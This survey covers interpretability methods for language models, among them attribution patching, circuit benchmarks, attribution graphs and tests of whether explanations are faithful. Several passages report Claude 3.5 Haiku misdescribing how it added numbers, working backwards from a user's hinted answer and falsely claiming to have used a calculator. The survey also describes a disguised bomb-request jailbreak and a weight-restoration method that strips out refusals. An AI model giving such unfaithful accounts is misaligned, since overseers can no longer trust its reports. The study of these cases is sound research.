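Every layer adds its update to the residual stream, so a component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose swapping a neuron's value changes the logit by +2 directly and by −1.8 through a later layer, for a total of 0.2. The later layer responds less to the full swap than a tiny change would suggest, so attribution patching, which relies on the slope, estimates the indirect effect as −1.99. Its estimate of the total is then 0.01, which is 20 times too small, although its estimate of the indirect effect is off by only about 11%.

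The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each of the network's *L* layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. It then averages the absolute values:

score(n) = [1 / (L − 1)] · Σₗ |Îₗ(n)|,

where Îₗ is the estimate without layer *l*. The divisor is L − 1 because one of the estimates removes the neuron's own layer, which always gives zero.

In a network with five layers, removing the neuron's own layer gives an estimate of 0, removing the layer that opposes it gives 2, and removing any of the other three gives 0.01. The score is 2.03/4 ≈ 0.51, which is more than double the real effect but large enough for the experimenter to test the neuron. With 33 layers the score would be only 0.07, because 31 of the estimates would leave the cancellation in place. GradDrop also needs *L* backward passes. AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections.

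Effects can also cancel across prompts. A component that raises the output by 2 on half of the prompt pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts.

If the two routes cancel exactly, activation patching itself gives zero. This can happen when later components compensate for a change to an earlier one. A neuron that promotes "Spain" would get a low score if removing it made other neurons promote "Spain" more strongly, even though it contributed in the original run. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect GradDrop to reduce it somewhat, because one of its estimates leaves out the layer that compensates.

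### How often the estimates missed something

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored neurons in one set of experiments and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in another. Besides the city prompts, they used an unfinished sentence in which Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives a drink to someone. The model should complete it with "Jessica". They also used a pair of unrelated texts, a set of 120 pairs about names, and a set of 100 pairs that called for "a" or "an". They measured the real effects by activation patching and counted how many runs each method needed to find the most important components.

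Attribution patching was more efficient than the alternatives, including patching random groups of components, and the corrections improved it further. The paper reports false negatives mostly as differences in rank, not counts. For the 12-billion-parameter model on the city prompts, many queries and keys with large effects ranked far too low, often where the swap changed attention a great deal. Recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components. Even with both corrections, a small minority of important components ranked too low.

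GradDrop helped most with a few neurons. Kramár and colleagues highlight the three worst errors that it corrected on the city prompts. For two of these neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. Later layers must have offset most of the direct effect of those two neurons. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its error, it must have been between different indirect routes.

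GradDrop made less difference on the larger sets, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts. Cancellation is therefore most serious for someone explaining a single answer. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For larger sets, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

They also provide a check for components the ranking missed. The experimenter patches random subsets of the untested components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. This bounds the largest missed effect at a chosen confidence level. The check assumes that component effects roughly add up, so it could overlook two components that matter only together.

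The experiments evaluate how AtP\* ranks neurons, not the sizes of its scores, so they support using it to find important neurons but not to claim that one neuron contributed twice as much as another. AtP\* also did notably worse on the name prompts when the test was reversed, with values from the original prompt put into a run on the other prompt. The researchers had no satisfactory explanation for this.

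### Testing a whole set of components

Activation patching tests components one at a time. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together account for how a model performs a task. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, measures how well methods find circuits. It has a public test set for developing methods and a private one for ranking them.

The test keeps the *k* highest-scoring components as they are and sets all the others to their values from a second prompt. Let D(k) be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer to the second prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

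Faith(k) = [D(k) − D(0)] / [D(all) − D(0)].

Faithfulness is 0 when every component has its value from the second prompt, and 1 for the intact model. The benchmark's score, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as *k* grows from 0.1% of the components to all of them. A random ranking gets about 0.25, because any ranking reaches a faithfulness of 1 once the circuit includes every component.

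*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on this benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well for finding circuits.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares many of the current methods on the benchmark, using 12 combinations of task and model. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Most of the scores are for whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

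One of these methods adapts integrated gradients to circuits. It moves the input embeddings in steps from the second prompt to the original one, averages the gradient at each internal component, and multiplies the average by the component's total change. Arora and colleagues call this version mathematically incorrect, because an internal value needn't change at a constant rate along the path. Suppose the value is *t*² after a fraction *t* of the path and the output is the square of that value. The value and the output both rise by 1, but the average gradient, and therefore the score, is 2/3. An exact version, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the component's change in that step and adds the results, which gives 1. In practice the two versions agreed closely.

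The number of steps mattered much more. The average CPR on the validation data was 0.46 for gradient times input, 0.82 for integrated gradients with 5 steps and 1.30 with 10 steps. Using 30 steps brought no further gain.

Relevance patching, or RelP, computes gradient times input with modified gradients, as LibraGrad does. It avoids the flat softmax by treating attention weights as constants, which means it ignores queries and keys. Its average was 0.72. Restoring ordinary gradients for the attention weights raised this to 0.85. AttnLRP, which also halves the gradients wherever attention multiplies two quantities, reached 1.32. This is about the same as integrated gradients with 10 steps, but AttnLRP needs only one backward pass.

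A method called GIM also halves these gradients, and it reduces saturation by making the softmax less steep in the backward pass. It averaged 1.31, no better than AttnLRP, which leaves the slope of the softmax unchanged. GIM and AttnLRP differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax change. But it suggests that for whole heads and MLP blocks, counting products twice does more harm than saturated attention.

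AtP\* was also within 0.03 of plain attribution patching on every task where the paper reports both. This is unsurprising because the softmax correction applies to individual queries and keys, while the benchmark scores whole heads. However, the paper describes attribution patching as another name for gradient times input, yet on the name task with GPT-2, for example, it reports 0.77 for attribution patching and 0.25 for gradient times input. Unless that difference is explained, the comparison is weak evidence about AtP\*.

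Exact activation patching averaged 1.15 over the 12 combinations, slightly below integrated gradients. So even perfect estimates of individual effects would not guarantee the best circuit. Two components that can each do the same job both get low scores, as with deletion in the first small network, so the circuit may leave out both.

### Where gradient times input fails

Arora and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on addition and on arithmetic with months, weekdays and hours. They first scored whole heads and MLP blocks, then individual MLP neurons. The table shows CPR on the test data.

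| Components | Method | Addition | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Random ranking | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Gradient times input | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | AttnLRP | 1.19 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 0.72 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Matryoshka attribution | 1.89 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.26 |
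| MLP neurons | Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MLP neurons | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| MLP neurons | AttnLRP | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| MLP neurons | Matryoshka attribution | 5.52 | 5.63 | 8.21 | 4.41 |

For whole heads and blocks, gradient times input did worse than a random ranking on all four tasks. On four tests of subject-verb agreement, however, it came within 0.04 of integrated gradients, so the failure depends on the task. It also depends on component size, since the gap disappears for single neurons. Kramár and colleagues had warned that gradients would probably be less reliable for large components, because swapping one is a bigger change and less likely to have a linear effect. On the original benchmark, poor gradient methods likewise disagreed with better ones mainly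 about MLP blocks, not attention heads.

CPR gives little weight to small circuits, so Arora and colleagues add a measure called compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the correct answer, averaged so that small circuits count for more. Integrated gradients also leads on compactness for neurons, scoring 0.49 to 0.55 on the four arithmetic tasks, compared with 0.27 to 0.38 for gradient times input. The local slope is therefore a poor guide to which small set of neurons is enough to get the answer.

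### Learning the scores

Matryoshka attribution learns its scores by training on pairs of prompts while the model's weights stay fixed. All scores start at zero. Each training step chooses a random circuit size *k* and gives component *i*, with score sᵢ, the weight

mᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ + c)),

where *c* is set so that the weights add up to *k*. A component with a weight of 0.7 takes 70% of its value from the ordinary computation and 30% from the second prompt. The training then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps preferring the original answer.

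For example, the scores (2, 0, −2) give the weights (0.71, 0.25, 0.04) for *k* = 1 and (0.96, 0.75, 0.29) for *k* = 2. Every weight rises with *k*, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones, and a single ranking has to work for all sizes.

The method is closely related to the gradient methods. In its simplest form, the first training step gives, on average, a weighted version of integrated gradients. Later steps recompute the gradients with the low-scoring components already partly replaced, so the scores can reflect how components work together.

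On the benchmark's private test set, Matryoshka attribution had a CPR of 5.6 for circuits made of connections between components, and the next best entry had 1.95. A CPR above 1 means that the circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the intact model does. Suppose three components add 3, 1 and −2 to the difference between the correct and incorrect answers' logits, for a total of 2. A circuit with only the first two has a difference of 4, twice the intact model's, so its faithfulness is 2. It scores higher because it omits a component that lowered the difference in the intact model, and an explanation based on the circuit would omit that component's effect too.

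The results for neurons suggest that this matters. Matryoshka attribution's CPR is four to six times that of integrated gradients on the arithmetic tasks, but its compactness is the same or slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.52. A variant that trains more often on small circuits beats integrated gradients on compactness in three of the four tasks, but its CPR is lower.

Arora and colleagues point out that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method. Adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores can't be complete, and they aren't linear either. More importantly, the user trains the scores directly for the question they want to answer, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. The scores could still be wrong, but the user can test them by intervention.

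One such test involved weights instead of activations. Arora and colleagues assigned learned scores to the weight differences between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which refuses harmful requests, and the base model from which it was trained. Restoring the highest-scoring 1% of the weights to their base values largely removed the refusals. The model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 81.0 to 79.5, and its instruction-following score fell from 74.7 to 71.7. When the researchers instead chose the weights with a variant of integrated gradients, the instruction-following score fell to 47.5. The learned scores were therefore much better at separating refusal from other abilities.

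These scores describe a whole set of prompts, not a single answer. A neuron that matters for only one name or number could receive a low score even if it determined the answer in that case. Arora and colleagues suggest training another model to score each example separately, but they have not yet done so.

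## A model that adds one way and explains another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is the method many people learn at school. But when the researchers traced which parts of the model had contributed to the answer, they found a different method.

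The model wrote this explanation without seeing any attributions, so the attributions serve only to check it. The researchers scored features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, rather than single neurons. A neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, which makes its score hard to compare with a sentence about carrying. They then drew the contributions between features as an attribution graph.

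### Two paths to 95

One path in the graph estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 contributing to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 contribute to a feature for that pair of digits, which contributes to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths favour 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The researchers found the same features whether they gave the model the bare sum or asked the question in conversation.

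In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain why the model needs a feature for the pair of digits. Before applying its threshold, a feature adds up a contribution u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second. A feature that detected sums of 5 in one step would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)],

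so if both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model avoids this by first recognising particular pairs, much as people memorise the addition table for single digits.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

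To check the graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features and ran the model again. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would have given a last digit of 2. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but the feature labels don't predict exactly what happens when the features change.

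The model's explanation is partly right, because the model did combine 6 and 9. But the graph doesn't support its claim that it carried the 1 and added 3 and 5 separately, because the tens digit came from an estimate of the size of the sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it can't be tested with a graph for "95", which shows how the model produced the answer but not the explanation.

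### From a model to a graph

To build the graph, the researchers first trained a replacement for the model's MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. In each layer *l*, it reads the residual stream xₗ and computes how active each feature is:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ),

where Eₗ is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU outputs zero for anything below a threshold. A feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, so the estimated output of layer *l* is

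ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ,

with another learned matrix D for each pair of layers. Training brings ŷₗ close to the real MLP output and penalises having many features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement produced the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose fairly hard prompts, which the original model got right but with less than 80% confidence.

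To explain a particular answer, they therefore add error nodes, which supply the exact difference between the real and estimated MLP outputs on that prompt. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation layers' divisors at the values they had when the model processed the prompt. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that the replacement works in the same way as the model.

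With these values fixed, everything between one feature and the next consists of additions and multiplications by constants. The contribution of a source *s* to a feature *t* is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the direct routes between them. Suppose the forum classifier has a feature for emphatic advice. It might receive 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a feature for bold text, −0.5 from a feature for slang and 0.4 from an error node, which add up to 2.9, its value before the threshold. Each edge is a gradient times an input. Because the function is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere, and averaging it along a path, as integrated gradients does, would change nothing.

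A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so they sum to 1. In the example, 3, −0.5 and 0.4 become 0.77, 0.13 and 0.10. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. Because the scaled edges are all positive, routes with opposite effects can't cancel in this calculation, so routes that really do cancel will look more important than they are. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour the full graph explains.

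Researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. The labels can be wrong even when the scores are right. Ameisen and colleagues, going by the texts alone, at first labeled the feature for 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5. They found the mistake by testing the feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can test a feature for, say, harmful requests this exhaustively.

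### What fixed attention leaves out

Fixing the attention weights keeps gradients from passing through the softmax, which avoids the errors that a flat softmax causes in attribution patching. But as with CP-LRP, the graph then shows only what information moved between tokens, not why it moved.

An attribution graph can omit the reason for an answer, which is sometimes what a user most wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph, the answer "B" comes mainly from a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step works through attention. The researchers found many prompts where this omission made the graphs "essentially useless".

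Their intervention experiments usually keep attention fixed too, which can change the result. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model began to comply with a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, then refused at the start of its second sentence. The graph suggested that features for a new sentence had prompted the word "However", which began the refusal. When the researchers switched these features off and kept attention fixed, the model mostly refused without saying "However". When they let attention change, it continued to comply. An experimenter who ran only the first version would conclude that the features affected only the wording of the refusal, when they also affected whether the model refused.

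The graph also includes only active features, so it can miss a contribution that works by keeping a feature inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to know why these features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown name.

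### Reasoning backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out its steps and gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4.

In the graph, the 4 from the user's hint and the 5 from the next step both contribute to features for dividing 4 by 5, which contribute to "0.8". The model worked backwards from the suggested answer and presented the result as a step towards it. A reader couldn't tell this from the output alone, because in radians the true cosine is about 0.76, so 0.8 looks like a sensible approximation.

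Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's steps consistently led to the new one. They ran the same test on a problem that used the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, and it always reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, despite some second-guessing. This comparison is the most convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on the replacement model.

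When given the cosine problem without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues think the model was guessing, though they acknowledge that the graph could have missed a calculation. Because the graph is incomplete, the absence of a step from it is weaker evidence than the presence of one.

The graph also doesn't show why the model used the hint, because that again depends on attention. The researchers chose the problem with a clear guess about what they would find, so the case doesn't show how well the method would detect backwards reasoning that nobody suspected.

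### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the researchers believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The addition and cosine cases therefore show that a model can misdescribe its computation, but not how often it does.

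A satisfying graph can still be wrong about the model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model, the measured effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences the graphs predicted. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

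The experiments on individual cases are less demanding than these measurements. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported the layer range where the effect was largest. For some early layers, their procedure guarantees that the effect on other features matches the graph. They consider changes in the model's actual output, such as the change from 95 to 98, to be the best evidence.

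Other researchers have since adopted the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that read both images and text, with a separate transcoder for each layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to models that generate images, where the graphs' predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, with the effects of switching off single sources. That is slightly below the figure for language models, though the tests differ in detail.

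"Two paths" may not be the best description of how language models add. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B has a general-purpose addition module that uses circular representations of numbers. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. This gives the last digit of the sum without a table of digit pairs. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. They see similarities between their results and other work on circular representations, so the two accounts may partly describe the same process, though neither resembles the explanation that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave.

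### Which contents a model can put into words

The addition case raises the question of whether the model could have described its two paths at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the internal contents that a model can report. They measure how a small change to the residual stream *h* at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

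J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying an internal vector by J, and then by the stored vectors for the possible outputs, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that, in an average context, the internal vector would make the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The averaging filters out effects that occur only in one context. Each token has a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues treat the reportable part of a vector as the part that a few of these directions can reproduce.

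In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced either the reportable part of its internal representation of that item or the remaining part with the matching part for another item. The reportable part accounted for 6–7% of the variance of a typical representation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remaining part when they made both changes equally large. This result is partly built into the method, which selects the directions in the reportable part by their effect on the model's words.

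Another experiment is harder to explain away. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers found much the same pattern across the eight passages they tested. The model must have continued the text using information about the language that its report didn't draw on.

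Sometimes a question makes information reportable. When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it had to keep track of the length to place the line breaks. No numbers appeared among the reportable contents, and swapping the directions that represent numbers didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. The model could therefore report the length, but not necessarily how it had kept track of it.

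The contents a model can report can also take part in its reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider, which the text doesn't mention. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such replacements produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on 50 similar prompts. If a model explained such an answer by mentioning the spider, the explanation could well be faithful.

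The evidence for arithmetic is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared among its reportable contents before the answer, 49. But the method has directions only for single tokens, so it has none for "a sum near 92". Swapping small numbers in other tasks often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside its reportable contents or the directions for those numbers are inaccurate. A model might therefore be able to report an intermediate result but not how it calculated that result.

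Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, connect this limited access to the addition case. They compare the model's explanation to those people invent for their own choices, but caution that the link in language models "isn't yet sufficiently documented". In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. A more direct test of the link would be to change one of the two addition paths and see whether the model's description of its method changes too.

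## Comparing what an answer used with what its explanation used

Lindsey and colleagues showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59, but this took a trained replacement model and a lot of manual work. A simpler check is to compute attributions for both the answer and the written explanation, then compare them. If a model labels the router answer as helpful because of the bold type but writes its explanation from the rest of the text, the two sets of scores should differ.

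Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, developed a measure of this kind called CC-SHAP. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer, and converts each token's score φⱼ into a share:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.

An input token that made the answer less likely has a negative share. An explanation has many tokens, so CC-SHAP averages each input token's share across them. The score is the cosine similarity between these averages and the input tokens' shares for the answer. It is 1 if the two sets have the same proportions and −1 if they are exact opposites.

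Suppose the bold type, the fix and the reason have shares of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in the label and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) in the explanation. The products of the matching shares add to 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21, and the squares of the shares in each profile add to 0.46. The similarity is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46. The bold type and the reason have swapped shares, yet the score is well above zero because all the shares are positive.

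Averaging over the explanation's tokens gives "because" as much weight as "fix". It also lets positive and negative shares cancel. If an input token has a share of 0.5 for one word of the explanation and −0.5 for another, its average across the two is zero, although it affected both.

### Low similarities in eleven models

Parcalabescu and Frank tested GPT-2 and several versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, with up to 40 billion parameters. They used 100 examples from each of five tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or which of two sentences violates common sense.

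The similarities were low. For explanations written after the answer, every model's average on every task was between −0.27 and 0.26. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than their base versions on all five tasks. On the sentence pairs, for example, Mistral's base version scored −0.08 and its chat version scored 0.18. Falcon showed no such pattern, and the researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and its score. These scores are hard to judge because nobody knows what a faithful explanation would typically score.

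When the researchers ran one task three times, the CC-SHAP scores barely changed, even though the models wrote different explanations each time. The researchers consider this an advantage over other tests, whose results varied much more. But it could also mean that the score depends little on what the explanation says.

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) replaces SHAP with a faster variant of LIME, which makes it possible to compare tens of thousands of answers with their explanations.

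### People, a net and tennis rackets

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model has to name the sport in an image of people on a tennis court. It answers "tennis" and explains, "They are holding tennis rackets." People rated this explanation convincing. But the heatmap for the answer highlights the people and the net, while the heatmap for the explanation highlights the rackets. Ambsdorf concludes that the explanation can't be faithful, because the model might have given the same answer without the rackets. Erasing the rackets from the image and asking again would test this directly.

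Ambsdorf's measure, Attribution-Similarity, uses integrated gradients and compares the profiles separately for the image and the text. It rescales each cosine similarity to a range of 0 to 1, so a score of 0.5 means a cosine of zero. An earlier measure by Wu and Mooney compared only the image profiles, using Grad-CAM.

To test the new measure, Ambsdorf used a system in which one network answers the question and passes its internal features to GPT-2, which writes the explanation. GPT-2 also receives the question and the answer as text, so it could write a plausible explanation without using the first network's features. Removing the text inputs should force GPT-2 to rely on those features and make the profiles more similar.

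On a dataset where the system judges whether a sentence fits an image, the text similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.65, while the image similarity stayed at about 0.50. On a dataset of questions about images, the text similarity fell from 0.64 to 0.49. A version of GPT-2 that received only the question and the answer scored 0.60 on that dataset. It had no access to the first network's features, so its explanations could only be guesses about how that network reached the answer. A fairly high similarity can therefore arise simply because the question has a few prominent words that both networks use.

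### What matching and differing profiles mean

Ambsdorf accepts that matching profiles don't prove that an explanation is faithful, because attributions don't show what a model does with the inputs it uses. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 and falsely said it had carried the 1. Both the answer and the explanation depended on the numbers in the question, so their profiles might well have matched.

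A model can write an explanation that denies an influence shown in the explanation's own profile. It has to use the bold markers to write "the bold type made no difference", so if the markers also determined the label, the explanation will be false even though its profile is similar to the answer's.

Ambsdorf nevertheless treats similar profiles as a necessary condition for faithfulness, as do Parcalabescu and Frank. This seems too strict. Suppose the model writes, "The label depends on the words 'Restart the router' being in bold." The model has to read those words to quote them, so they will score highly for the explanation even if only the bold markers affected the label. The explanation is then true, but the profiles differ. Ambsdorf argues that one network can't faithfully explain another on every input without modelling what the other does. That is a good reason to expect the inputs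 that mattered for the answer to influence the explanation too, but other inputs can still influence the wording.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and the existing tests of written explanations measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. They don't claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness. A model's answers and explanations could be consistent because separate internal processes happen to agree, or because the model has learned to make them consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the existing tests to a police interrogation, which can take many hours to expose an inconsistency.

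As evidence, they ran CC-SHAP and seven existing tests on the same models and examples. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, between 1% and 65% of explanations passed on the sentence pairs, depending on the test. CC-SHAP agreed most often with a test that inserts words into the input, but the agreement was weak. On the sentence pairs, their correlation was between −0.06 and 0.12 for every model.

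### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) presents the insertion test, which needs no attributions. The experimenter inserts a word into the input and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the new explanation should mention the inserted word.

In one example, a model reads that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument with a symphony orchestra. It has to decide whether this supports the sentence "A tall person in a suit", contradicts it, or does neither. The model answers "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the researchers change the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer becomes "contradiction". The new explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

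Atanasova and colleagues tested small T5 models on three datasets, trying up to 32 insertions per example. Some insertions were random adjectives and adverbs, and a second model trained for the task wrote the others. On the sentence pairs, 31% to 37% of the examples had at least one insertion that changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. The range was 43% to 52% for choosing which of two sentences violates common sense, and 49% to 59% for common-sense questions. Trying more insertions would probably reveal more failures, so these percentages aren't overall rates of unfaithfulness.

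Parcalabescu and Frank's objection has less force when an explanation fails this test. If adding "blue" changes the answer, the word has an effect, whatever happens inside the network. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be indirect, since an inserted word could shift the model's attention to other parts of the input, which then determine the answer. They argue that the explanation should still mention the word, and they expect such cases to be rare.

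### Measuring how far the answer moved

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses in the insertion test. An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes, because it mentions every inserted word. The test also measures only whether the answer changes, so an insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% counts, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not.

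Their alternative, the correlational counterfactual test, measures how far an insertion moves the probabilities of all the labels:

shift = ½ · Σ |P(after) − P(before)|.

With two labels, the shift is 0.02 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. Over many insertions, the test then calculates the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Suppose four insertions cause shifts of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the first two words, the correlation is 0.96. If they mention only the first and third, it is 0.19. Repeating the whole input no longer improves the score, because an explanation that mentions every word gives no information about which words mattered.

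Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2 models. These are the results when the models answered first and then explained:

| Task | Model size | Answer changed but explanation omits the word | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 7 billion | 32.5% | 0.245 |
| Sentence pairs | 70 billion | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 7 billion | 30.4% | 0.047 |
| Common-sense questions | 70 billion | 24.1% | 0.083 |
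| Sentences that violate common sense | 7 billion | 81.3% | 0.040 |
| Sentences that violate common sense | 70 billion | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The percentages are shares of the insertions that changed the answer. By this measure, explanations look most faithful on the common-sense questions, but the correlations there are close to zero because the explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question, including words that had little effect on the answer.

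The correlational test still only checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word, so it misses synonyms and ignores how the word is used. In one example, the researchers added "joyous" to a description of some horses, and the model explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This counts as a mention, but so would "the horses are joyous, but that is irrelevant".

Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that asking a model for an explanation may change how it decides. In Siegel and colleagues' results, the largest Llama 2 model was right on 85.5% of the sentence pairs when it answered first, but only 74.9% when it explained first. An explanation written before the answer may therefore describe a different decision from the one the model would otherwise have made.

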